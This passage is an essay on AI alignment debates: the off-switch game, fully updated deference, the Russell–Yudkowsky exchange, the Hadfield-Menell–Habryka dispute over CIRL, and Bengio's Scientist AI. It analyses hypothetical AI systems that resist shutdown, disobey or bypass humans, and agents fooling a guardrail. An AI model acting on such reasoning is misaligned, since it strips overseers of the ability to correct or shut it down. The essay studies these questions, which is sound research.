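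Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledged that an overconfident robot will be hard to correct, while one with too little confidence will be useless. They also thought that robots should sometimes refuse to defer. For example, a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool should not let the child switch it off.

Later work examined the game's assumptions. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017), which grew out of one of the local workshops MIRI supported, gives the robot's best choice for any beliefs and any pattern of human error. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, modelled humans who reason imperfectly and found that the machine must still be uncertain about their preferences, or it will not leave the off switch working. But uncertainty may not be enough, as an example in Neth's *Off-Switching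 Not Guaranteed* (2025) illustrates. An assistant is deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for Alice, and thinks the booking is equally likely to have any value to her between −10 and 90. Booking at once is worth 40 on average, and asking first is worth 40.5. If Alice's answer misrepresents her preferences more than about 1.2% of the time, because of a bad connection, a lie or self-deception, the assistant does better to book without asking.

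The original game also assumes that the human knows everything relevant that the robot knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024), by Garber, Subramani and colleagues including Russell, drops this assumption. In its example, an assistant has code for deleting some files that works on only one of two versions of an operating system. Only the human knows which version the computer runs, only the assistant knows which version the code suits, and they cannot tell each other. Code for the old version fails harmlessly on the new one, but code for the new version crashes a computer running the old one. If the assistant always asks before running the code, the best average payoff is 1. If it runs the old code without asking and asks only about the new code, the average payoff is 1.75. The best strategy therefore bypasses a perfectly rational human some of the time. Garber and colleagues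 also found that giving the human more information can make the assistant defer less.

### Fully updated deference

Many alignment researchers' objection to assistance games starts from a limitation that the off-switch paper mentions in its conclusion. In the game, the robot can learn about the human's preferences only from what the human does with the switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues noted that a robot with other sources of information might disable the switch, learn what it needed, and then decide what to do.

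MIRI stated the objection in *Problem of fully updated deference*, an article from about 2017 on Arbital, a website for which Yudkowsky wrote much of the alignment material. The article describes a hypothetical AI system that considers three possible goals equally likely to be the right one. The system starts pursuing the first, sees its programmers reach for the shutdown button, and concludes that the first goal is wrong, which leaves the other two equally likely.

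Suppose achieving the right goal is worth 100 and achieving the wrong one 0. If the system picks one of the two goals, or splits its effort between them, it can expect 50. Suppose also that the programmers, who know the right goal but are less capable, would get 70 after shutting the system down. Shutdown is the best of these options, which is the argument for expecting an uncertain machine to cooperate. But the system could also resist shutdown, study people until it knows which goal is right, and then pursue that goal for nearly 100. A system that foresees this has a reason to resist before it has learned anything more.

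Arbital explains why designers cannot block this option by making the system believe that it can never find out which goal is right. The system accepts shutdown only because it expects people to act on the right goal. If they do, it can learn the goal by watching them. If their behaviour reveals nothing about the goal, the system has no reason to let them take over, and it will pursue an average of the remaining goals.

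Whether this resistance would be bad depends on what the system has learned. If the right goal was among the possibilities and the system identified it, the system does what people want, and turning it off would be a mistake. Hadfield-Menell told Filan that a machine which had truly resolved its uncertainty through correctly designed inference would not need an off switch. He added that people's preferences may drift, in which case there would always be more to learn. But people want an off switch for the case where the designers left out the right goal. The system will then settle on a wrong one and resist being turned off, just as it would if they had written in a wrong goal from the start.

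Russell's own group found some evidence that such omissions matter. Hadfield-Menell described simulations he ran with Smitha Milli in which a person repeatedly told a robot which of ten actions to take, and the robot could obey or use its own judgement. The robot eventually ruled out irrelevant considerations in its model of the person, but if the model left out considerations the person cared about, the robot could become confidently wrong, sometimes disobeying in the first round. The simulations were simple, but they produced the kind of failure MIRI had in mind.

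### Russell and Yudkowsky's exchange

In October 2022 Scott Alexander tried to explain the dispute in *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference*, a post on his blog Astral Codex Ten that includes responses from both Russell and Yudkowsky. CHAI is Russell's centre at Berkeley. Alexander described MIRI as having two worries that came before the question of shutdown. The first was that nobody knew how to make a modern AI system play an assistance game. The second was that nobody knew the correct rule for inferring what people want from what they do, since people are inconsistent and often don't know what they want.

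Russell objected that the first worry applied only to deep learning, in which engineers train a large neural network rather than write its reasoning. He pointed out that programmers had built rule-based systems for decades, and that even AlphaZero, the game-playing program, is partly an old-fashioned search program. Yudkowsky answered "Fair enough" and narrowed his claim. He doubted that such training methods would keep a system pursuing its intended goal once it was generally intelligent. He also said that programmers could specify a goal only in terms of a system's sensory data or in an environment they fully understood. They could reward a system for what a webcam showed, but did not know how to give it a goal about the actual paperclips in front of the camera. Russell was right about the original claim, but the narrower version still covers most of the systems people now worry about.

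On the second worry, Alexander had written that inferring preferences only moves the problem up a level, because someone must still get the inference rule right. Russell replied that by this standard computer science had never made any progress. If someone asks for the square root of a trillion-digit number, an algorithm that provably finds it is a real advance over guessing. Yudkowsky agreed that a rule for learning human preferences is almost certainly much simpler than a full description of them, but objected that nobody had such a rule, and that learning the wrong preferences through a clever rule does nothing to make a machine accept shutdown. Russell's and Yudkowsky's points are both correct and do not conflict.

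Russell's third objection was that the machine would let people switch it off after all. It would begin by giving some probability to a wide range of preferences people might have, and would act cautiously, ask permission and keep observing while it gradually narrowed them down. Russell said that being absolutely certain of something false "should never happen". Yudkowsky replied that a machine stops exploring when it no longer expects to find useful evidence, which can happen long before it is certain. He added that the machine can also predict when it will stop and protect itself in advance.

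Russell then applied the off-switch game to MIRI's example. He said the machine is proposing to do nothing and keep observing. If people might object, perhaps because the machine is using scarce resources or blocking the train tracks, it should announce the plan and let them decide, as it would with any other action. He did not see the problem if observing is guaranteed to be harmless.

This reply works inside the game. A perfectly rational human would interrupt the observation only if that made things better, so the machine loses nothing by asking. But a machine dealing with real people has to allow for their mistakes, so it defers only while it thinks they are less likely to be wrong than it is. As it learns, its estimate of its own chance of error falls, but its estimate of theirs may not. Eventually it may stop deferring, and whether that is a disaster depends on whether its estimate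 is accurate.

Russell also thought the example was rigged. He argued that the machine could become certain of a terrible goal only if its designers had given zero probability to everything except tiling the universe with paperclips in one of three colours. If they excluded people's true preferences but included something close enough to secure 99.9% of the value, people would still be far better off than through their own efforts. Yudkowsky answered that any rule anyone knew how to state would lead a machine to a goal so far from human values that maximising it would destroy everything of value, and that even a machine with a perfect rule would do the right thing but not let people shut it down.

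Alexander did not say who was right. He thought the disagreement depended on whether a machine could end up with an uncorrectably wrong idea of what people want. That seems right, and the mathematics supports part of each position. Russell showed that the paperclip example depends on an extreme starting assumption. Yudkowsky argued that uncertainty offers no protection once learning has settled on the wrong answer, which follows from the same calculation that makes deference attractive. But neither man showed how wrong a realistic machine would be, since Russell assumed his 99.9% figure and Yudkowsky assumed a total loss. The objection refutes the hope that uncertainty about preferences can guarantee a working off switch, but it does not show that a machine built on assistance games would turn out badly.

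### "Math poetry" and the deep learning problem

Rohin Shah, who did his doctorate at Russell's centre and later joined DeepMind, accepts much of MIRI's analysis but is less troubled by it. He compares assistance games to coherent extrapolated volition, Yudkowsky's older idea of an AI system that does what humanity would want if it knew more and thought more clearly. Shah calls that idea "English poetry about what we want" and assistance games "math poetry about what we want", since neither is a method for building such a system.

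Shah is comfortable with a well-designed assistant that refuses to be turned off. Parents devoted to their toddler's interests, he says, would not kill themselves if the toddler angrily wished them dead. He also expects such an assistant to be extremely careful about learning. With billions of years to improve the universe, it could sensibly spend a thousand years learning one fact about human preferences, provided the fact had more than a one in a million chance of doubling the value of the result. He worries more that small design mistakes might be fatal, though he isn't sure they would be, since a machine would have to misread an enormous amount of evidence to conclude that people don't mind being murdered.

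Hadfield-Menell is similarly modest about assistance games. He told Filan that they are "first and foremost" an analytical tool, and that building current systems as solutions to them would not meaningfully reduce existential risk. He thinks current methods cannot track the kind of uncertainty that a really dangerous system would need. He believes the theory is useful for identifying what researchers should work on, especially how to estimate uncertainty about goals.

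A separate reason Shah doesn't work on assistance games is that they fit deep learning badly. In the theory, designers build in the possible preferences and the rule for updating them. In deep learning, they choose a training objective and a procedure searches for a network that scores well on it. Many networks could score equally well. Some might stay uncertain about what people want and look for evidence, while others might only behave that way in the situations that came up in training. The theory describes the first kind of network but not how to get it. Unlike fully updated deference, this problem would remain even if designers knew exactly which possible preferences to include.

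### Research in 2025 and 2026

Russell's group has since made assistance games work at a much larger scale. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) presents an assistance game set in a version of the building game Minecraft, in which an assistant that can't see the plan helps a person build a house. The game has more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals, while earlier assistance games had fewer than 20.

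A standard reinforcement learning method, PPO, failed almost completely. An untrained assistant places most blocks wrongly, so the assistant trained with PPO learned to place hardly any. Laidlaw and colleagues got much better results by training a network to predict both the plan and the person's next move, then using AlphaZero's search method to choose actions based on those predictions. With a simulated person, this new assistant built 26% of the house and reduced the number of blocks the person had to place or break from 245 to 179. An assistant trained to imitate a human expert built about 3%. Human participants rated the new assistant's helpfulness 3.1 out of 5 on average, compared with 1.7 for the imitator and 4.0 for a human expert. The new assistant also learned from corrections. When it built the walls too high and the person broke one of the extra blocks, it removed the others.

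This is good evidence for what Russell told Yudkowsky about combining deep learning with programmed search. But Minecraft is the easy case that Yudkowsky had allowed for, since the programmers understand the environment completely and can define a correctly placed block. The assistant performed equally well when Laidlaw and colleagues removed the search from the finished system and let the network choose its actions directly. That saves computation, but the system no longer uses an explicit estimate of what the person wants to choose its actions, so Shah's objection applies again.

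Laidlaw and colleagues proposed training chatbots with assistance games instead of human ratings, which can reward a chatbot for fooling the raters. The messages would be the moves in the game, and the user's task would be the hidden goal. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) applies part of this idea to a conversational assistant that works out when a clarifying question is worth asking. The assistant's model of the user is deliberately different from the simulated users in the tests, which is a sensible precaution given the results with Milli's robots.

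In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026), Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, including Russell, studied a human and an assistant who play many rounds and have to learn each other's signals. They gave the first efficient methods with a proven guarantee. Over enough rounds, the pair's average reward approaches at least 63% (1 − 1/*e*, where *e* ≈ 2.718) of what the best fixed pair of strategies would have earned. They also proved that no efficient method can guarantee a higher share unless a standard assumption of computer science is false. The guarantee holds only if the human's preferences in each round do not depend on earlier rounds. The assistant also sees the reward after every round, which makes its task easier than in the original proposal, where it had to infer from behaviour how well it was doing.

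These projects measure how well an assistant helps, not whether it would accept being turned off. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) returns to that problem by adding a shutdown instruction to the assistance game. The machine should neither block nor cause its own shutdown, and otherwise do its work. As the title indicates, uncertainty about human preferences is now only one of several requirements. Another is that the machine's preferences about being on or off be independent of its preferences about everything else.

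## The dispute over whether assistance games got a fair hearing

Dylan Hadfield-Menell, first author of the CIRL paper, believes critics misread the paper even though they were right about the idea in it. He argued about this on Twitter for five days with Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, and more than a dozen other people joined in. The exchange dates from about 2025, since one participant said GPT-4 had come out roughly two years earlier and Hadfield-Menell said he was speaking up a decade after the events.

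### A language or a solution

Hadfield-Menell began by charging that the LessWrong alignment community "seems intentionally designed" to keep out people with different intellectual commitments. His main example was CIRL, which he had meant as a language for analysing alignment problems. If researchers state exactly what the human knows, what the machine knows and what each is trying to do, they can compare proposals and see which problems look solvable. Theorists often start from unrealistic assumptions, and he never thought that the CIRL game described every alignment problem.

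But people kept telling him that CIRL did not solve alignment, which he already believed. He says that for ten years they came to his lab, approached him at workshops and conferences, and even gave talks in his office. The strongest claim he could find in the off-switch paper was that an appropriate level of uncertainty about objectives "leads to safer designs". He would have been more sympathetic if critics had answered that uncertainty matters but is not enough, and had then worked on how to preserve it. Instead, they used his framework to argue that the whole approach was a dead end.

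Whether CIRL is a solution or a language for analysis changes what counts as a refutation. If it is a solution, it fails as soon as people make mistakes that the model assumes they never make. Researchers using it as a language for analysis can drop that assumption and work out what changes, as later work on the off-switch game did. On that reading, CIRL also helps people state the problem of fully updated deference clearly, and Habryka himself said that arguments over CIRL had produced useful explanations of that problem.

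### Habryka's answer

Habryka called it crazy to complain that the community had dismissed CIRL. He estimated that LessWrong had over 100 posts and at least 500 comments on CIRL, making it one of the site's 20 or so most discussed research directions. He said that at least five people had worked on it full-time for years, and that he had read the paper more than five times and spent over 50 hours on the subject himself. He asked what else the community could have done. He thought it had given CIRL too much attention, because Russell's centre had drawn very smart people into work that most of them later considered a poor use of their time.

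These figures respond well to a charge of neglect, but Hadfield-Menell's main charge was that people had misread the paper. Both men's accounts could be true if a hundred posts attacked a claim the paper never made, and Habryka did not say how many of the posts dealt with the paper itself.

He explained the misreading by saying that Russell had presented CIRL as the new framework for developing AI, both to academics and in his popular book *Human Compatible*, and that the critics were responding to Russell. As an example of the claims from Russell's side, Habryka quoted a line stating that a machine has a positive incentive to let people switch it off "if and only if it is uncertain about the human objective". The mathematics doesn't support so strong a claim once people can make mistakes, so the critics had a real overstatement to correct.

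Habryka compared the situation to a paper on nuclear deterrence. If one author thinks the approach is interesting but unwise, while a far more prominent co-author tells everyone that it solves deterrence and that the United States should adopt it immediately, Habryka said, the first author should expect people to argue with him about whether it works. Hadfield-Menell replied that they should argue with the co-author. If a company's publicity department oversells a technical method, he said, people should criticise the publicity and still read the paper for what it claims.

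Habryka also pointed out that Hadfield-Menell had never posted a comment on LessWrong to correct the record. Hadfield-Menell agreed, but he had explained the idea to many LessWrong readers in person, for about as many hours as Habryka had spent studying it, and he expected a post to go badly. Habryka thought one medium-sized post would have been enough, because Hadfield-Menell's own view of CIRL appeared almost nowhere in writing.

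That last claim is only partly right. In his series of posts on value learning, Rohin Shah had written that CIRL "is not meant to be a blueprint for a value-aligned AI system". He had also linked to an interview in which Hadfield-Menell described CIRL as a definition of how a human and a robot can act rationally together. A careful reader of the forum could have found this correction, but it was in someone else's post, and readers had to weigh it against everything Russell was saying.

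### Lawrence Chan and the informal poll

Lawrence Chan, who did his doctorate at Russell's centre and knew LessWrong well, gave the most informative account. He agreed with Habryka that Russell had described CIRL differently and that Hadfield-Menell had not made his case on the site. He also accepted that LessWrong had discussed the idea a lot, but "not super well/charitably". He guessed that the typical commenter had not read the paper, or had heard criticism of it before reading it. Typical commenters also cast most of the votes, so they strongly influenced which criticisms did well. He thought MIRI was partly to blame for how its people treated the work in person and described it in writing.

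Chan thought the confusion extended beyond LessWrong. He said that some papers from Russell's centre had treated CIRL as an algorithm to improve rather than as a framework. He also said that the share of academic reviewers who understood the distinction was "embarrassingly low", and that reviewers had harshly criticized one framework paper because they mistook the framework for an algorithm. This contradicts Hadfield-Menell, who said that other academics had paid CIRL little attention but had understood it. Chan's account is easier to check because he named particular papers.

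In a 2022 comment on Scott Alexander's post about Russell and Yudkowsky, Chan reported that another student at the centre had run an informal survey on the debate, and that two-thirds agreed more with Yudkowsky than with Russell. Chan leaned the same way. He also estimated that fewer than half of the people there focused on the risks of highly advanced AI, and that perhaps a quarter of that group worked on CIRL, which would be at most one in eight overall.

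The poll is second-hand, and Chan gave neither the wording nor the number of people who answered. According to Habryka, the centre also attracted many people connected to LessWrong, so its students were not fully independent judges. Even so, they had chosen to work near Russell and had plenty of opportunity to hear his reasons. If most of them still sided with Yudkowsky, hostility to an outsider is a poor explanation for the objection.

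The result is a weaker answer to Hadfield-Menell, who also denied that CIRL solves alignment. Someone could side with Yudkowsky in that debate and still think LessWrong had misread the 2016 paper, as Chan did.

### The famous co-author

Habryka said that he would judge Hadfield-Menell's ideas on "all the context I have available", including tweets, conversations, the arguments of co-authors and the author's reputation among peers. Hadfield-Menell, an academic, wanted people to judge the paper on its content, regardless of who wrote it, as reviewers do at conferences that hide authors' names. Habryka, the head of LessWrong, was arguing against something close to the norm in the site's founding texts.

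Habryka's position is more reasonable than it sounds. He was talking mainly about how to find out what an idea is, and a set of equations does not explain what it is for. According to Habryka, the CIRL paper does not contain the phrase Hadfield-Menell now used, that CIRL should serve as a standard of optimal behaviour. Yudkowsky's argument for ignoring authority applies only when the reader has the speaker's whole case, and here part of it was missing. Andrew Critch, a researcher who had often corrected misreadings of CIRL, guessed that about a quarter of LessWrong's readers shared Habryka's approach. Habryka guessed at least 95%, reasoning that hardly anyone would deliberately ignore what authors say about their own work.

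But another reason Habryka gave for concentrating on Russell was that Russell was more influential and more widely respected, and had the stronger research record. This meant using eminence to decide whose account of a joint paper to discuss. In effect, the critics deferred to Russell on what the paper meant even though its first author was telling them something else, but they did not defer to him on whether assistance games would work.

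Russell was busy and hard to reach, so people took their objections to his graduate student, Hadfield-Menell, who said they saw him as an "avatar for Stuart." As the paper's first author, he spent years answering for Russell's public statements. He would have avoided this if he had written the paper with another unknown student instead of someone famous, but it might have attracted far less attention.

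Hadfield-Menell suspected a second kind of deference, to Yudkowsky. He came to think many of the people who argued with him were repeating what they took Yudkowsky to believe. He also worried that the real standard for a good LessWrong post was whether Yudkowsky would like it. Damon Sasi, another participant, answered that people there respect Yudkowsky and often listen to him but contradict him all the time.

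Jan Kulveit, an alignment researcher who posts on LessWrong, thought the two sides were talking about different people. He distinguished the site's active users, who are diverse and often critical of it, from an older core around MIRI whose members think well individually but are slow to change their minds as a group. He also described a "mob" around that core that adopts the core's tastes. He thought Hadfield-Menell's complaints applied best to the mob and hardly at all to the active users. Hadfield-Menell said this made sense to him.

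### Three other complaints

Kulveit also complained about a public comment Yudkowsky had left on one of his posts. The post argued that alignment problems arise at several boundaries between people, AI systems and institutions, and that these problems interact strongly. Yudkowsky's comment began "Just to state the reigning orthodoxy among the Wise" and said that one boundary was very different from all the others. Kulveit objected that Yudkowsky never considered what would follow if the post's premise were true. Habryka thought the comment was rude but relevant, since a claim that one boundary is different bears directly on how to treat them together.

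Habryka is right about the comment's content, but its opening still breaks the site's request that commenters give their perspective without invoking authorities. Hadfield-Menell cited it as the top comment on the post, but he was mistaken about how readers had received it. Kulveit corrected him, pointing out that its Alignment Forum score before the Twitter argument was only 1, which meant that experienced members had voted it down. After he posted the link, the score rose, and he suspected that people were voting for their side.

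Michael Cohen complained of indifference rather than hostility. In *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, Cohen (2020) had described an agent he designed with Marcus Hutter, a theorist of idealised AI agents. The agent assigns a probability to each of many possible models of the world. It takes the most probable models until their combined probability reaches a chosen level, then rates each plan by the worst result that any of them predicts. It leaves a decision to a human mentor when the mentor seems likely to do better than the agent's pessimistic rating of its best plan.

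Suppose a pessimistic agent cannot tell whether its rewards depend on satisfying its operators or on which keys someone presses on a particular keyboard. An agent that believed the second theory might take over the world to control the keyboard. The pessimistic agent recognizes that this would make the operators very unhappy, and so would earn it little reward if the first theory is right. It keeps satisfying them instead, which does well under either theory.

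Cohen and Hutter proved that designers can make the agent pessimistic enough that, with probability as close to 1 as they like, it will never take an action that immediately causes a given kind of unprecedented event, such as everyone probably being about to die. The designers need only set an upper limit on how complex the event is to compute, without defining it formally. The proof assumes that one of the agent's models of the world is exactly right. Cohen added that the agent was "definitely not tractable" and that it might never become much better than people at anything if it was pessimistic enough to be safe.

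On Twitter he said that LessWrong readers had seized on limitations like these without asking whether anyone could overcome them. He suspected that people resisted the result partly because accepting it would mean lowering their estimate of the risk. Habryka instead blamed the paper's difficulty, and said that equally dense work with gloomier conclusions also gets little attention. Cohen himself had warned readers that people who read drafts without knowing the notation needed two or three hours, even when they skipped the proofs.

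The post did get little attention. It has a score of 28 on the Alignment Forum, where the only comment is Shah's summary for his newsletter. Over the next 13 months, at least three posts, including an issue of that newsletter, and two comments linked to Cohen's post. None of this shows why readers were uninterested. Someone could test Cohen's suspicion by comparing his post with similarly technical ones that made the risk look worse, but neither he nor Habryka offered such a comparison.

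The third complaint is impossible to check. Hadfield-Menell said that while he was in graduate school, an economist published a paper on alignment and posted about it on LessWrong. The paper had the form "if X, then Y", and readers could take it to mean that alignment was easier than Yudkowsky thought. Commenters attacked X as false and ignored the reasoning from X to Y. The economist asked Hadfield-Menell what the point of engaging was and, as far as Hadfield-Menell knows, never worked on alignment again.

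Hadfield-Menell would not identify the economist or link to the post because he did not think it was his place. Habryka first guessed that the story was largely misleading, since in his view LessWrong is unusually good at separating "if X, then Y" from "X and Y". He later allowed that the exchange probably had not gone perfectly. The story helps explain why Hadfield-Menell stayed away from the site, but without the comments it is very weak evidence of how the commenters behaved. Critch did report a similar habit, saying that when he wrote that something would help with AI risk, he could count on replies that it would not be sufficient.

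### The wider charge of insularity

Transformer made a broader version of the complaint in December 2025, arguing that AI safety researchers and their funders are so close that they can mistake groupthink for truth and let a few ideas dominate. Alex Altair, who had been choosing members for a research team, said it was much easier to take someone he knew than to vet "literally a random person from the internet".

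The article's main example is mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out how a neural network computes its answers. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, called the surge of interest in the field misguided and attributed the surge to the leadership of Anthropic and associated grantmakers. Researchers who study language processing complained that newcomers ignored their conferences and reinvented existing methods. Google DeepMind pulled back from some of its interpretability work the week the article appeared.

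That example also counts against the charge, since Hendrycks runs a safety organisation and one of the largest employers in the field changed course. The article came from inside the network it describes, because the main funder of Transformer is Coefficient Giving, which has put more than $205 million into work on advanced AI since January 2024.

Hadfield-Menell thought the insularity went beyond social ties. He said the community held an almost religious belief, which it refused to examine, that an advanced AI system would be perfectly rational and fully informed, even about its own goal. David Krueger had made a related point on LessWrong. He said that when established academics see forum members take for granted that AI systems will be rational agents, some conclude that the members are at the peak of "mount stupid", meaning very confident and very ignorant.

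Hadfield-Menell agrees with Yudkowsky about what follows from assuming perfect rationality. *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, the later paper he is proudest of, shows that under very general conditions a system that optimises a slightly incomplete objective without limit will drive what people value close to its minimum. He says he told Yudkowsky that the problem probably could not be solved under Yudkowsky's assumptions. Hadfield-Menell took this as a reason to question the assumptions, but by his account Yudkowsky treated perfect rationality as non-negotiable.

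Habryka defended the community, saying that LessWrong was far more open than any academic field because anyone could post and read all the discussion. He added that an outsider who submits to a journal might wait six months for a confusing rejection, and that publishing on existential risk before 2022 had been "absolute hell". Esben Kran, a researcher who publishes in academic venues, objected that machine learning conferences give feedback within about a month. He thought many papers on existential risk had failed because they were weak, went to the wrong venue or brought LessWrong's notation into fields that were 60 years old. Habryka is right that posting on LessWrong is easier than publishing a paper, but Hadfield-Menell and Cohen were complaining about the quality of the response, and being allowed to post does not show that the response was good.

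Another reply is that a field should be dismissive when most of its work is bad. In a post-mortem of the alignment field, John Wentworth, a researcher who posts on LessWrong, called almost all of its research trash and praised the ILIAD conference as one of the few exceptions. Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, who had helped organise ILIAD, objected. He shared some of Wentworth's worries and thought mathematical work was neglected, but he called the blanket dismissal unfair and uninformed. He also thought contempt for mainstream ideas, long present around MIRI, was growing as the rationalist community lost relative influence.

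One commenter asked Gietelink Oldenziel whether he was only asking critics to be less snooty, and what they should do if they have found flaws that will defeat any attempt at alignment unless fixed, and have explained them to tens or hundreds of newcomers, only for nearly all to carry on regardless. This is a serious question, because politeness would be a poor reason to keep quiet about a fatal flaw. But when Gietelink Oldenziel said that people in the criticised fields understood the problem very well, the commenter replied "I don't believe you", citing conversations with them and their choice of research. Someone who treats continued disagreement as proof of misunderstanding cannot discover that the newcomers were right.

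In an earlier forum discussion, one user suggested a compromise: the forum could have a dedicated place to discuss the obstacles to CIRL, so that critics would not need to raise them under every post about it. The user's reason was that many research programmes appear to have fatal obstacles when people from rival programmes look at them.

Outsiders have since widened the argument beyond research. *A big-tent or small-tent AI safety movement?* (2026) criticizes public debate for treating those who warn of extinction as either benevolent or evil geniuses, and rarely considering that they might be sincere but wrong. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* (2026) argues that the movement needs a broader base to achieve its goals. A protest outside Anthropic's office in March 2026 drew at most a couple of hundred people, nearly all of them white and most of them men.

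### CIRL and the five tests

The critics of CIRL did worst on the test of addressing the text. Chan offered a guess about typical commenters, and Hadfield-Menell gave a specific example. A 2018 workshop paper by Ryan Carey claimed to differ from earlier work, including a paper by Hadfield-Menell and Smitha Milli, by allowing for errors in the machine's model of what people want. Milli and Hadfield-Menell had already studied such errors and said so in their summary. Russell's publicity cannot explain the slip, because Carey was responding to the research itself. The slip is small, though. MIRI's main objection does better on this test because it develops a limitation that the off-switch paper states in its conclusion.

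That objection easily passes the test of being specific, since Russell was able to answer it with a calculation of his own.

Russell also got to reply, and Yudkowsky responded to him point by point. The critics were late to consider Hadfield-Menell's reply. Near the end of the Twitter argument, Habryka spent over an hour writing a summary that conceded a good deal. A conversation with Daniel Filan had shown him something he had missed in the off-switch paper. He now thought that Hadfield-Menell's intended use of CIRL had received little engagement, that this was sad, and that many people had probably made some kind of mistake. Hadfield-Menell refused to read past the summary's opening, which disputed his account of academic norms. He had also told his followers that Habryka thought he deserved to feel unwelcome, which Habryka had not said.

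CIRL was tested more thoroughly than most alignment proposals. Researchers worked on it full-time for years and eventually ran the Minecraft experiments, although much of this work took place at Russell's own centre. They mainly tried to build assistants with it, whereas Hadfield-Menell had intended it as a way to analyse proposals. Chan thought it would have taken him about 25 hours to analyse one that LessWrong readers already cared about, and he regretted never doing so.

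The nearest comparison for how unknown authors are treated is Cohen's theorem, which, like CIRL, came with a proof, unrealistic assumptions and a hopeful conclusion. The comparison is rough because CIRL was easier to follow, had a popular book behind it and had years longer to attract discussion, and because Cohen's co-author Hutter was well known. Still, CIRL got hundreds of comments, while Cohen's post got almost none. If Russell's name made a difference, it brought the idea much more attention, a good deal of it hostile.

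## Yoshua Bengio's Scientist AI on the forums and before governments

Michael Cohen's theorem about a pessimistic agent drew almost no comments on LessWrong. He later co-authored a much better-known proposal, Yoshua Bengio's Scientist AI, a system with no goals of its own. Bengio sketched the idea in May 2023 but didn't publish the full mathematical argument for its safety until June 2026, so for three years LessWrong readers judged the proposal without its central argument. Three months after the argument appeared, Canada and Germany committed up to C$300 million to the project.

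### A change of mind after ChatGPT

Bengio knew the arguments about AI risk long before he acted on them. He told Rob Wiblin on the 80,000 Hours podcast in April 2026 that he had known about the danger of losing control of AI for more than a decade. David Krueger, then his student, had introduced him to the idea, and he read Stuart Russell's book in 2019. Wiblin recalled that Bengio had called such worries "ridiculous" in The New York Times that year. Bengio thought he had meant the Terminator films, with their time travel, but admitted he had been hiding behind the belief that the danger was very far off. He was working to make AI smarter and wanted to feel good about his work.

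The release of ChatGPT in late 2022 made that belief hard to keep. Bengio said that reason alone is too weak to overcome such a motive in most people, and that love for his children moved him. He then looked for someone who could reassure him, but the people who thought everything would be fine failed to do so.

This history complicates deferring to him. Bengio already had his Turing Award in 2019 and had already met the main arguments, yet in 2023 he reached the opposite conclusion about what to do. People who simply followed him would have switched sides when he did. He favours his later judgement and blames the earlier one partly on wishful thinking. But Wiblin pointed out that people explain away safety researchers' fears in the same way, by saying that the researchers read too much science fiction. Bengio agreed that there was no substitute for answering the arguments one by one.

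### "AI scientists" and the tool AI objection

In his blog post of 7 May 2023, Bengio distinguished AI "scientists", which would build theories from data and answer questions, from AI "executives", which would act in the world. He suggested banning powerful AI executives unless someone proved them safe, and leaving all decisions to people. People would then not need to solve the alignment problem, because they would not have to give the system goals.

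The system would use Bayesian inference. In principle, it would consider every theory that fits the observations, give simpler theories higher probabilities, and average their answers. No computer can list every theory, so a large neural network would approximate the result. Bengio conceded that his design did not solve the political problem of getting every country and company to respect the ban.

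A LessWrong user posted the full text the next day, remarking that it looked a lot like older proposals for "tool AI". That idea goes back at least to Holden Karnofsky's 2012 critique of MIRI, where he suggested that a powerful AI system could work like Google Maps, which shows the best route and leaves the driving to the user. In an old forum discussion, *What exactly is the difference between a “tool” and an “agent”*, one commenter argued that if the mathematics of an advanced system is wrong, calling the system a tool will not help, and that getting the mathematics right for a tool isn't much easier, though the commenter allowed that there might be some difference in safety.

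The user who shared Bengio's post recommended an older essay by the pseudonymous writer Gwern as the best response. Gwern argues that tools tend to become agents for two reasons. First, companies will build systems that act, because systems that have to wait for a person to approve each step are slower and less useful. Second, agents are better even at thinking, because a system that can choose which experiment to run, document to read or calculation to continue will learn more from the same effort than one that only takes in what it receives.

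Someone could accept both reasons and still think Scientist AI much safer than an agent, because neither implies that a predictor will secretly develop goals. Bengio had also proposed a ban because he expected people to want agents. The essay is a stronger objection to the hope that the world would settle for AI scientists, and the market has since supported that objection.

The comments were mostly friendly. Readers were glad that such a senior scientist took the danger seriously, and several asked for more detail, including what was supposed to make the system safe. One pointed out that a simple program that repeatedly asked the system what to do next might be enough to turn it into an agent. Another defended Bengio, arguing that a system that never connected its symbols to itself or its surroundings would have no reason to seek power. One reader compared him to the Karnofsky of ten years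 earlier and hoped that similar arguments would lead him to see his mistakes. The comparison was kindly meant, but it treated Bengio as a beginner who had yet to learn what the community already knew.

The most thorough early response came from another user, who quoted the post section by section and grouped the idea with tool AI and similar proposals. The user said they had no disagreements with the technical section, and objected mainly that people with bad ethics could still use a safe AI scientist to do harm. Bengio had partly acknowledged this problem, and he now gives it more weight. He told Wiblin that a small group using AI to seize power is probably more likely than accidental loss of control, partly because he thinks he can see how to prevent such an accident.

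### Critics of the 2025 paper

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Bengio, Cohen and colleagues turned the sketch into a research plan. They treated agency as a matter of degree that depends on a system's intelligence, goals and means of acting on the world. Scientist AI would have plenty of intelligence but as little as possible in the way of goals or means of acting. It could also serve as a guardrail by checking the actions that less trustworthy AI agents propose.

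In June 2025 Bengio founded LawZero, a nonprofit in Montreal, to build Scientist AI. The lab began with 15 staff and $30 million, enough for about 18 months, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio launches nonprofit LawZero AI lab* (2025).

At least two LessWrong users then wrote detailed criticisms. One listed about twenty worries, many with page numbers. Among them was that the system's predictions would be wrong, because it was supposed to predict as though its answers had no effect on the world, but people would act on those answers. The user also worried that a cleverer agent might fool the guardrail about the purpose of its actions, and that choosing among networks by their accuracy might still produce one with hidden goals. The user called the paper the latest in a long line of "oracle" proposals, and said none had worked out well because people could gain more money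 and power by building agents.

The other critic made a more basic objection, that a system that never acts cannot learn what causes what. Data may show that two things occur together, but without causal assumptions or experiments, nobody can tell whether one causes the other or something else causes both. A commenter replied that some assumptions are readily available, such as that causes usually precede effects and that people usually describe causes correctly. The critic answered that such a system would only index human knowledge and not be a scientist.

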